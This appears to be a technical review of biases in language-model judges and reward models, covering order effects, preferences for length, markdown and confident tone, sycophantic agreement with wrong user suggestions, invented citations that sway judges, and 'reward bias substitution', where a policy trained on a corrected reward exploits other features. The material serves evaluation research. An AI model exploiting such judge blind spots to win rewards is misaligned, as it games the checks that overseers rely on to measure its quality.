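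If a judge finds two stories equally good and has to pick one, the choice is arbitrary. A judge that always breaks ties in favour of the first story will flip to the other story whenever the order is reversed, without being wrong about their quality. A high flip rate on near-identical stories therefore doesn't show that the judge would prefer a bad story to a good one.

GPT-5.4's results support this interpretation. It had the highest flip rate on the stories, but in Tampered ML, where one design is usually better, it was right in exactly one order for only 16% of pairs. The comparison is rough because the tasks and reasoning settings differed, but the gap is large.

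Indifference doesn't fully explain these results, though. The models could decline to give a decisive answer, so when they flipped, they had stated a preference that didn't hold when the order was reversed. They also rated the first story an average of 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale. Indifference wouldn't cause that gap, which would favor any system whose outputs always came first.

The study of summaries tested whether flips are more common when two texts are very similar, and found almost no difference in similarity between flipped and consistent pairs. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, flipped pairs averaged 0.876 and consistent pairs 0.868. The researchers suggest that all their summaries were so similar that judges relied on position because they had few other differences to judge by. But similar texts can differ in quality, since changing 2% of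 a proposal in Tampered ML was enough to make it unsound. The result therefore leaves open whether flips are concentrated in pairs of nearly equal quality.

### What the remedies correct

All the common remedies remove an average advantage for one position, but they differ in cost and in what they leave uncorrected.

| Remedy | Calls for *n* options | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
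| One random order | 1 | A systematic advantage for either side | Individual verdicts that depend on order |
| Both orders of a pair, with disagreement as a tie | 2 | Verdicts that depend on order | Undecided pairs |
| Each option once in every position | *n* | An average preference for a position | Effects of which options come before or after each other |
| Every permutation | *n*! | All average effects of order | Differences that the judge can't detect |
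| Each option scored separately | *n* | The order of the options | Lower accuracy, and the order of any rubric |

With four options, every permutation means 24 calls, and with five it means 120. For a pair, two calls already cover every order.

Calling the judge in both orders doesn't make it more accurate. Opus 4.6 was right in both orders on 43% of pairs and split on 46%. If a coin flip settles the split pairs, the total is 43 + 23 = 66%, the same as its per-order accuracy. This holds for any judge, because per-order accuracy always equals the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders plus half the share of split pairs. The second call is useful because it shows which verdicts to trust. Opus 4.6 gave consistent verdicts on 54% of pairs, and about 80% of these (43/54) were right.

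If the judge gives probabilities, averaging them over both orders can reveal a preference that split verdicts hide. Suppose the judge gives the better option a probability of 0.9 when that option comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The verdicts are split, but averaging removes the bias towards the first position and gives 0.6, which favours the better option. If the average is 0.5, there was no preference to recover, and averaging over more orders won't create one.

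In long lists, combining a model's answers from several orders can also improve accuracy. Shuffling gives the right answer a chance to appear early, and a model's wrong choices tend to vary from one order to the next. With 160 options, both this method and a series of comparisons within small groups raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B by about 20 percentage points.

Developers rarely need to test every order. In the rubric experiments, averaging over ten orders improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, mostly for strongly biased judges. Three orders gave 70% of the total gain and five gave 87%, while ten calls with the same order gave only 8%. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect.

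Letting the judge declare a tie can increase disagreement between the two orders. In the study of summaries, adding an "Equal" option did so in six of eight settings. With the article first, GPT-5-mini reversed its choice less often, but in 26.4% of pairs it answered "Equal" in one order and picked a winner in the other, so its total disagreement rose from 27.1% to 39.2%.

The researchers also had judges compare the summaries one criterion at a time. In this format, letting judges answer "Equal" and having them write an analysis first together cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. But when judges had to pick a winner, the format had raised disagreement in seven of eight settings, so part of the reduction only offset that increase. For GPT-4o-mini with the article first, disagreement was still 36% with both additions, compared with 28% when it picked the better summary overall. With both additions,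 the judges named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons and answered "Equal" both times in 51% to 67%. Nobody collected human ratings of these summaries, so it is unclear whether the ties were correct. In the story benchmark, the model with the lowest flip rate, at 20%, likewise covered only 55% of pairs. Reports of a consistency score should therefore include the share of pairs that the judge decided.

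Ebadian and colleagues also had models rate each proposal separately from 0 to 100, and checked whether the sound design got the higher average score. Every model was less accurate than when it compared the two designs directly, by 4 to 19 percentage points, and Opus 5 scored only 68.8%. Opus 4.6's accuracy fell the least, probably because the order of the options had already lowered it in direct comparisons.

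A cheaper option is to estimate the effect of order and subtract it. *DIAL* (2026) builds on statistical models of paired comparisons that include the order of presentation. In the simplest version, the log-odds that the first option wins are

*q*₁ − *q*₂ + *δ*

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the qualities of the options and *δ* is the advantage of coming first. Developers can estimate *δ* from comparisons in varied orders, without running every pair twice. But a single *δ* assumes the same push for every pair. It would be close to zero for GPT-4 on MT-Bench, where flips in opposite directions cancelled out, and the correction would do almost nothing about the 18% of verdicts that depended on order.

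None of these methods affects a preference that doesn't depend on the order of the options. The judges of dictionary definitions favoured their own output by up to 73.3 percentage points, and a judge that always chooses its own definition will choose the same one in both orders.

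## Tests that edit length, style and other surface features

To test whether a model favours length or style, researchers have to change the text itself, not just reverse the order of two answers. They then compare the scores before and after the edit. Ideally, such a counterfactual edit changes only one feature.

Tests of reward models usually measure the margin, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. *DynaCF* (2026) recalculates the margin after neutralising the preferred answer's formatting, wordiness or tone. Suppose the preferred answer scores 3.0 and the rejected one 2.2, but the preferred answer scores only 1.9 without its bullet points. The margin falls from 0.8 to −0.3, so the preference depended on the bullet points. This conclusion is safe only if the edit changed nothing else and the bullet points didn't make the answer better. Both conditions are hard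 to meet, especially when the edit changes length.

### Cues that leave the answer unchanged

The cleanest edits add a note beside the answer. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on 4,500 questions with seven kinds of cue. Four of these left the wording of the answer intact, and the table shows how they changed the scores of Llama-3.1-8B on a scale from 1 to 10. The favourable figures are averages over the study's nine benchmarks.

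| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reviewers who found the answer helpful or unhelpful | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Social group of the author | −0.19 | −0.94 |
| Statement about how carefully the answer was revised | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Source, such as GPT-4 or GPT-2 | +0.01 | −0.38 |

Unfavourable cues lowered scores more than favourable cues raised them for all seven judges. Across all kinds of cue, unfavourable versions lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by up to 0.94 for the other judges. Favourable versions raised it by 0.02 to 0.24 points, excluding the two kinds of cue whose favourable versions lowered scores.

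A judge may have reason to consider a note that 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful, since the note would be evidence about the answer if it were true. It is spurious here because the researchers made it up. The same reasoning can't justify the effect of the favourable note, which lowered the score by almost half a point even though it reported that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful.

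### Rewriting twice

To change an answer's length, tone or formatting, researchers usually have a language model rewrite it, but the rewriter tends to make other changes too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model scores film reviews differently when they start with a vowel, which it shouldn't. When GPT-4o rewrote one typo-filled review to begin with "Great" instead of "It", it also corrected the typos without being asked.

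| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the right answer of zero, because neither has typos. The RATE method averages the second comparison over many texts. If an answer *y* has the feature, its contribution is

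*R*(rewrite with the feature restored) − *R*(rewrite without the feature)

where *R* is the reward. Answers that lack the feature go through the same two steps in the opposite order.

To test the method, Reber and colleagues added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. The more typos they added, the further the single-rewrite estimate moved from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

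The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score adds to the effect of the feature. The first assumption is plausible for typos but doubtful for length. Shortening an answer removes details, and lengthening it again may add different ones, so the two rewrites can differ in content as well as length.

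Reber and colleagues also applied RATE to several leading reward models of 2024. It gave much smaller effects of length than simply comparing the average scores of long and short answers. They suggest that the "length bias" in earlier reports may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons. One reward model, built to correct another model's tendency to score long answers higher, had improved less than it appeared to in the simple comparison and may have begun to penalise complexity.

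### Padding or content?

A longer answer may score higher because it is better. Maths problems avoid this difficulty because a solution can be made longer and stay correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models incorrect solutions averaging 184 words and correct ones averaging 171. They then replaced the correct solutions with longer versions averaging 477 words. A model without length bias should pick the correct solution equally often in both cases.

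None of the five models did. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions were their normal lengths, but usually picked the correct solution when it was the long one, so it was rewarding length. Several newer models sometimes chose a short wrong solution over a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

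Model judges differ in the same way. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* (2026), which shares its title with the study by Shi and colleagues, tested five judges released in 2024 and 2025. One test used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and the right verdict was a tie. Another compared markdown answers that had headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. Each score below is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other one.

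| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only judge with a noticeable preference for brevity, but its score of −0.12 reflects a difference of only six pairs, which could be chance. The larger positive scores are better evidence of a preference for length. In 25 further pairs, the shorter answer was a truncated copy of the longer one, and all five judges picked the complete answer in at least 88% of cases. So even the judges that favoured brevity or were neutral about padding preferred longer answers when the extra length added content.

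A preference for markdown would be reasonable if formatting helps readers. Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs, and they preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time. The sample is small, but at least some of the judges favored markdown much more than the people did.

Soumik also compared nine ways of improving the judges. The most successful combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and a second call with the pair in reverse order. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human verdicts by 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points, to 71.0%. Because this method returned a tie whenever the two calls gave different verdicts, some of the gain may come from pairs that people had also called ties. Higher agreement also doesn't show that the judges'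 preference for markdown had weakened.

### Hedging and flattery

Reward models tend to penalise expressions of uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models gave the higher score to the one without the hedge. A good reward model would score the hedged answer higher, since doubt about a wrong answer is appropriate.

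To test for flattery, the researchers took questions that each reward model could already answer correctly, added a suggested answer to the user's message, and checked whether the model gave that answer the highest reward.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
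| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

The second column is a control. The models answered all of these questions correctly without a suggestion, so a correct suggestion should have left them at 100%. DeBERTa fell to 60%, so almost any addition to the prompt may have confused it, and its 63% is weak evidence of flattery. The evidence is much clearer for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which handled correct suggestions almost perfectly but followed wrong ones more than half the time.

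### False authority and warned judges

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three judges for seven biases, with 500 examples of each. Three of the tests were new and used edits that strengthened the wrong answer while weakening the correct one. In the authority test, for example, the wrong answer cited invented studies and the correct answer cited nothing. Editing both answers makes these tests sensitive, but they can't show which edit caused the errors.

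All three judges did worst on false authority, where the wrong answer included invented citations. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78.8% of the time on this test, compared with 99.0% when the wrong answer sounded more confident. Both tests used the same set of questions, so question difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap. Invented citations also change more than style, because a real study would be a reason to believe the answer.

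The researchers tried two remedies. One added a warning about the bias to the prompt, and the other had the judge critique its first verdict and then decide again. The table gives accuracy on the authority test.

| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

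Self-critique improved results for 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias, across all seven biases. On the authority test, it corrected 28 of Claude's 106 errors, while the warning corrected 62. In the typical failure, the critique correctly identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still classified the verdict as unbiased.

These gains may overstate what the remedies would achieve in practice. In the authority test, the correct answer never had the citations, so a judge that reacted to the warning by always picking the answer without them would score 100%. A fairer test would include correct answers with genuine citations, so that too much suspicion of citations would lower accuracy. The critique prompt also named the bias. When the prompt mentioned only "any systematic bias", Claude's accuracy on the authority test was 80.8%, 2 points above its accuracy with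 the standard prompt.

### Self-preference

Judges often pick their own answers, as in the comparison of dictionary definitions described earlier. They may do so because they can identify the answer as their own, because they favor the style they write in, or because their answers are better. Changing the label on a fixed text tests the first explanation. Yin and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 either that a verdict under review was its own or that it came from another model. Its accuracy after the review differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between the two labels, so the label didn't make it defend a verdict.

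Style is harder to isolate. Fein and colleagues estimated how closely each answer in a large set resembled a given language model's writing by comparing the answer's probability under that model with its median probability under several others. The correlation between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but for individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. The researchers did not edit the answers, so part of the correlation may reflect real differences in quality between models' outputs.

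In another 50 of Soumik's pairs, one answer came from Gemini and the other from Claude. The judges varied in their preferences and did not consistently favour answers from their own model family. The three studies measured different things, and none of them rules out a preference for a familiar style.

### Edits that should change the score

A complementary test removes information that should affect the score. If the score doesn't change, it must have been based on something else. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, ran this test on 26 judges that score answers about images. They replaced the image or the question with a blank or an unrelated one, and measured how far the score fell as a share of the largest possible fall. On a 1-to-10 scale, a drop from 9 to 5 gives (9 − 5) ÷ (9 − 1) = 0.5. The table shows the average for four judges.

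| Judge | Black image | No question | Black image and no question | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.278 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.589 | 0.917 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.200 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.082 | 0.158 | 0.223 | 0.208 | 0.989 |

At this rate, an answer that GPT-5.1 had rated 9 would still get about 7.5 with the picture completely blacked out. All four judges detected when the answer didn't fit the question, so they were using the text, but two of them hardly compared the answer with the image. Removing the question is a less decisive test, because a judge can sometimes infer it from the answer.

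The measure counts drops in the score but treats rises as zero, so random variation alone gives a judge a value slightly above zero. A result such as 0.082 could be mostly noise. Harmless edits by Lee and colleagues, such as changing the image's look but not its meaning, changed the scores much less.

### Correcting for length

The simplest correction is a regression. Developers estimate how much the reward rises with length and subtract that amount:

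adjusted reward = reward − *g* × length

where *g* is the estimated slope. This works for any feature that a program can count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and markers for bold text.

However, the slope also includes any reward that longer answers earn by being better. Suppose the reward rises by 0.5 per 100 words. Answer A has 300 words and a reward of 4.0, and answer B has 100 words and a reward of 3.4. Removing the full effect of length deducts 1.0 for A's 200 extra words, which lowers A to 3.0 and puts B ahead. But if half of the slope reflects useful content, the right deduction is 0.5, and A stays ahead at 3.5. The regression gives the same slope in both cases, so it can't show which deduction is right.

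The estimated slope also depends on which answers go into the regression. Some questions need longer answers, so the slope across all questions can differ from the slope among answers to the same question. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein et al., 2026) tested a published length correction that fits a smooth curve instead of a straight line. Across all questions in the AlpacaEval set, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value. Among answers to the same question, the four newer reward models had negative correlations after the correction, three of them stronger than before. The same-question result matters more because reward models are usually used to compare answers to one question.

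Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal representation of the text. They averaged the difference between the representations of long and short correct solutions, which gives a direction **p**, and removed the part of each representation **h** that lies along it:

**h** − (**p** · **h**) **p**

This cut the average correlation from 0.10 to 0.04 among answers to the same AlpacaEval question. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to maths problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same approach failed for flattery because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses.

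Yang and colleagues' method does not require anyone to specify the surface feature. Their reward model splits its representation into two parts and calculates the reward from only one. Training discourages the other part from carrying information about people's preferences. But if annotators favoured long answers, length helps predict their choices, so it could end up in the part that determines the reward.

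### When one bias replaces another

A correction that lowers the reward for length can still make the model trained on that reward worse, because the model will exploit any other feature that raises the reward. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

They demonstrated it by training Llama-3.2-3B with a recent Skywork reward model and subtracting a penalty for each token. They used three penalty levels, including zero, and repeated each run with four random seeds.

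| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in the runs without a penalty, so the penalty caused the damage rather than the training in general.

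The mechanism is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the model expressed more confidence because reward models score confident answers higher. But hedges also add tokens, so a length penalty would discourage them even if confidence had no effect on the reward model's score. Shorter answers may also leave less room for working out the facts. Fein and colleagues list this reward model among those that had overcorrected for length, so the penalty may have added a bias rather than removed one.

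The theoretical argument doesn't depend on this experiment. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each standard deviation of extra length and one for each standard deviation of extra confidence, and training raises the reward with a penalty of weight 1 for departing from the starting model. In the linear case that Lamparth and colleagues analyse, average confidence then rises by 1 + *ρ* standard deviations, where *ρ* is the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers. If a correction removes the reward for length, average confidence rises by 1 standard deviation.

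| Correlation *ρ* in the starting model | Rise in confidence before the correction | Rise after it |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

In the first row, the correction doubles the rise in confidence, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed. Before the correction, the reward for length limited this rise, because longer answers were less confident. Only the starting model differs between the three rows; the reward model, the correction and any fixed set of test answers could be the same in all of them.

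Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score calculated on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers quality, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer. Developers can tell them apart by training one model with the original reward and another with the corrected reward, then measuring the quality and other features of what each model writes. This is feasible for trivia questions but not for open-ended writing, where nobody knows the true quality of the answers.

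The researchers also surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Quality fell in at least one setting for five of them. Another twelve reported better outputs after training but did not track the other features, and the rest did not measure quality after training. Substitution could be widespread, but most of these papers contain no evidence either way.

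### How much of length is legitimate?

Length is also associated with features other than content and padding, some good and some bad. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts in which other users judged that the poster had behaved badly. Responses that took the poster's side were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the post. Disagreeing politely seems to take more words, so a length penalty could reward flattery.

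In their training experiment, however, the length penalty had no statistically significant effect on flattery. A correlation between two features therefore shows where a bias might move, but not that it will. Preference data alone also cannot show how much credit length deserves, the same problem described earlier for judges that favour elaborate answers.

### Looking inside the judge

Edits show that a cue changes the score but not how. Xu and colleagues recorded the internal state of three open-weight judges just before they gave a score, with and without each cue. The average change gave a direction **v** for each kind of cue. They then shifted the state directly:

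**h**′ = **h** + *α***v**

A positive *α* made the judge score a clean answer as though the cue were present, and a negative *α* brought the score of an answer with the cue nearly back to its original level. Random directions of the same size had effects at least ten times smaller.

Part of this effect may arise because **v** simply represents "give a lower score", since Xu and colleagues calculated it only from examples where the score had moved by at least two points. If so, the direction for a different cue should work equally well. When they swapped one in, it had less than half the effect, but still 2.8 to 4.5 times that of a random direction. The directions therefore seem to be partly specific to each cue and partly shared. Xu and colleagues claim only that shifting the judge's state along **v** is enough to change the score, not that the judge normally uses this direction.

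A simple classifier used these directions to predict which answers with unfavourable cues would lose at least one point, without needing an edited copy of each answer. On three benchmarks absent from its training data, it ranked a random pair of affected and unaffected answers correctly 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a language model that read the text. These benchmarks used the same kinds of cue as the training data, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would detect an unfamiliar bias. The classifier also requires access to the judge's internal states, which most commercial models don't provide.

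Detecting a cue is much easier than detecting its effect. A classifier correctly identified from the model's internal state whether an answer had an unfavourable cue about 97% of the time on the same measure, including cases where the score stayed the same. So a cue that is detectable inside the model may not have influenced the verdict.

### Do the judge's reasons reveal the cue?

Most judges can explain their verdicts, and audits would be easy if their explanations included the features that affected those verdicts. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether they do, using five small judges (7 to 9 billion parameters). In most of the tests, a language model wrote two paraphrases of the same summary. The researchers then labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program, swapped the labels, or added meaningless badges.

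Swapping the labels hardly moved the verdicts in the direction the labels suggested, but the explanations changed even when the verdict didn't. The size of that change is uncertain. The paper reports average distances of about 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, which by its own formula would mean that the two explanations had almost opposite meanings. That is unlikely when both justify the same verdict, and the distances in the paper's other experiments were below 0.3.

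Those other experiments added redundant text to one summary or made its tone more assertive. With the standard prompt, verdicts shifted towards the edited summary by 4 to 11 percentage points. When the edit was redundant text, 30% to 55% of the explanations used matching language, such as praise for detail. An auditor would therefore find no trace of the cue in many of the explanations.

Asking the judge to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency increased the shift to 8 to 14 points. The criteria may have given the judge more ways to justify its preference. In a second protocol, the judge first wrote notes with quotations, then scored the summaries from those notes alone, without changing the notes. This cut the shift to between 0 and 2 points. Part of the improvement may come from ties, which the protocol produced for 82% to 94% of the nearly equivalent pairs.

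Tapwal and colleagues also showed the judges the true labels after each verdict under swapped ones. With the standard prompt, the judges changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% under the protocol that began with notes. Tapwal and colleagues attribute this to the labels, but they report no control in which the judge simply had to answer again, and small models may change their verdict whenever they are asked twice. The paper also gives no confidence intervals, so the contrast between protocols is more trustworthy than any single figure.

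## Forecasters of research results, checked on subsets of the test set

If researchers suspect that a model favours newer methods, they can split the existing test pairs by outcome and compare its accuracy on the pairs that the newer method won with its accuracy on the pairs that the older one won. A model that follows the shortcut should do worse on the second group. Editing the pairs is a poor test for many features of research ideas, because making a method newer or more specialised turns it into a different method.

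### Training on published comparisons

Wen and colleagues took both ideas in each pair from the same paper, because results from different papers may reflect different experimental settings. They removed pairs with fewer than three benchmarks and pairs in which each idea won on the same number of benchmarks. Every test pair includes at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers, and the rate of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of cross-checks.

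GPT-4.1 picked the winner in 51.4% of the 1,585 test pairs before fine-tuning and in 77.0% after training on the 6,000 older pairs. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and counted the model as wrong if its pick changed with the order.

Two further tests were much smaller. The full system, which also searches for related papers, got 29 of 45 pairs about language models right, while a majority vote of five experts got 22. On 33 pairs from unpublished projects, the system got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Each of these 33 pairs compared a new idea with a baseline, so a rule such as always picking the baseline might also have scored well, but the paper doesn't report how often the baseline won.

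### What "random guessing" means here

When a model has to be right in both orders, independent coin flips score 25%, and a random guesser scores 50% only if it keeps the same choice in both. Wen and colleagues describe models without fine-tuning as no better than random guessing, but they don't report how often GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in both orders. Its average accuracy across the two orders could therefore be anywhere from 51.4%, if it never changed its answer, to 75.7%, if it was right once in every remaining pair. For the fine-tuned model, the range is 77.0% to 88.5%. Fine-tuning may have taught GPT-4.1 a lot about which ideas work, or it may mainly have stopped the model from choosing based on the order.

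Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan report the missing figure for their own models in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from language-processing leaderboards on the website PapersWithCode, and used 10,619 for training and 869 for testing. No idea appears in both sets, but they didn't split the data by date, so the test pairs are not later than the training pairs. They scored answers in the same strict way as Wen and colleagues but treated 25% as the chance level.

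The table gives results in percent. The last column adds half the share of inconsistent pairs to the first column.

| Model | Right in both orders | Same answer in both orders | Right when consistent | Right per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 20.1 | 29 | 69 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7 | 59 | 68 | 61 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 61.1 | 89 | 69 | 67 |
| Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning | 77.1 | 94 | 82 | 80 |

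The first three models range from 20% to 61% under strict scoring, but each was right about 69% of the time when its answer didn't depend on the order. Much of the difference in their strict scores therefore comes from position bias and noise. The models may still differ in ability, since each was consistent on different pairs and those may have been the easier ones. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3's strict accuracy by 57 points but its accuracy per order by only 24.

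The training data included every pair in both orders, which probably explains why the fine-tuned model was so consistent. Versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning gave the same answer in both orders on about 88% of pairs. But Llama 3.1-8B did so on only 70% after fine-tuning, so training on both orders doesn't always make a model consistent.

### When the newer method usually wins

A paper's proposed method is usually newer than its baselines and usually beats them. A model could therefore do well on pairs of ideas from the same paper by picking the newer one. Wen and colleagues removed dates from the descriptions, but a language model may still recognise a method's era from its components. The researchers split their test set into pairs that the newer idea won, pairs that the older idea won, and pairs whose ideas appeared within three months of each other. The fine-tuned model's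 accuracy was not sensitive to recency.

In Mule and colleagues' training data, the newer idea won 57% of pairs and the older idea won 18%, while the remaining pairs contained ideas from the same year. The table shows the fine-tuned Qwen3's accuracy on the test set in percent. The researchers measured difficulty by the gap between the two ideas' benchmark scores, counting pairs with the widest gaps as easy. The last column, calculated from the number of pairs in each group, shows the score of a rule that picks the newer idea, or makes a fixed random choice if both ideas are from the same year.

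| Difficulty | Pairs | Newer idea won | Older idea won | Same year | All pairs | "Pick the newer" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 494 | 79.6 | 62.3 | 62.8 | 70.9 | 63.6 |
| Medium | 284 | 90.5 | 83.6 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 68.0 |
| Easy | 91 | 89.0 | 58.3 | 83.3 | 84.6 | 83.5 |
| All | 869 | 84.9 | 69.7 | 65.4 | 77.1 | 67.1 |

The recency rule, which always picks the newer idea, would beat GPT-5's 61.1%, and on the easy pairs it scores within about a percentage point of the fine-tuned model. But the fine-tuned model clearly uses more than recency, because it was right on 69.7% of the pairs that the older idea won, where the rule is always wrong.

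Mule and colleagues emphasise the recency bias on the easiest pairs, where the model's accuracy is about 31 points higher when the newer idea won. But the older idea won only 12 of those pairs, and the model got 7 of them right, so one more correct answer would have narrowed the gap by 8 points. The 17-point gap on the hard pairs is better evidence, because it rests on 240 pairs that the newer idea won and 106 that the older one won.

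The same-year pairs show why gaps like this are hard to interpret. Recency neither helps nor misleads on these pairs, so if the groups differed only in recency, same-year accuracy should fall between the other two. Overall, it was the lowest of the three, so these pairs are probably harder for other reasons.

The researchers argue that recency is a legitimate signal, since newer methods tend to perform better. This is reasonable for comparing a new method with an old one, but they also propose using the model to shortlist ideas generated by AI systems, which would all be equally new. The 65.4% on same-year pairs is a better guide to that use than the headline 77.1%. A model that favours modern-sounding methods could also reward ideas for using fashionable components.

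One of the models trained with reinforcement learning justified some of its choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. Yet its accuracy was 76.1% when the newer idea won and 73.0% when the older one did, a much smaller gap than the fine-tuned model's. Its explanations, like those of the judges described earlier, are therefore weak evidence of how much it relied on recency.

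Balanced data did not always prevent a preference for length. The winning idea had the longer description in 52% of training pairs, and the fine-tuned model showed no significant length bias. But two of the models trained with reinforcement learning were about 12 points more accurate when the idea with the longer description won. Mule and colleagues suggest that rewarding only the final answer reinforces such preferences. The results also don't rule out that the models already preferred longer text before this training.

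### Shortcuts proposed by a language model

Researchers can only sort pairs by features they think of. Besides recency, Wen and colleagues tested length and found a slight bias towards longer ideas. They also added the names of famous labs, such as OpenAI, to the descriptions of losing ideas, and report that the system was resilient to this change. This test would expose a preference for famous labs that GPT-4.1 had before it was trained on the pairs. It tells us less about what the model learned from those pairs, because their descriptions cover the ideas and probably seldom name a lab.

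To widen the search, they had a language model propose shortcuts:

1. The language model saw five random pairs, with the ideas that the forecaster preferred in one group and the ones it rejected in the other, and described how the groups differed. Repeating this gave 500 hypotheses, such as "more focused on specific application areas".
2. For every test pair, a language model then judged whether the winning idea had the proposed feature to a greater degree than the losing one. If so, the pair went into the "supported" subset, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Otherwise it went into the "unsupported" subset.
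3. The researchers discarded hypotheses that held for fewer than 25% or more than 75% of the pairs, which left 289.

They flagged a hypothesis if the forecaster's accuracy on the unsupported subset was below 62%.

| Hypotheses | Number | Accuracy, supported | Accuracy, unsupported | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 289 | 81.3% | 68.5% | 12.8 points |
| Flagged | 34 | 82.1% | 61.3% | 20.8 points |
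| Cleared | 255 | 81.1% | 69.4% | 11.7 points |

Wen and colleagues conclude that the system is robust to most of the proposed biases, since 88% of the hypotheses passed. But even the hypotheses that passed have an average gap of almost 12 points. Most of that gap is unlikely to be chance, because the smallest subset the rules allow has about 400 pairs, which gives a sampling error of only about 2 points on its accuracy.

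The threshold of 62% is also arbitrary. The flagged hypotheses average 61.3%, so lowering the threshold to 60% would have cleared most of them. The threshold also doesn't depend on accuracy on the supported subset. The hypothesis that the forecaster prefers ideas tailored to specific domains has an accuracy of 80.6% on that subset and 62.0% on the other. Another hypothesis, about innovative architectures and training strategies for specific data or tasks, has 83.2% and 64.6%. Both gaps are 18.6 points, but the first hypothesis is exactly at the threshold, while the second is 2.6 points above it.

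The 289 hypotheses are not independent tests either, because many describe similar features. A third hypothesis, that the forecaster prefers ideas focused on specific application areas, closely resembles the first, but its accuracies are 79.2% and 73.0%, a gap of only 6.2 points. Small changes in wording can therefore affect the result by changing which pairs count as supported.

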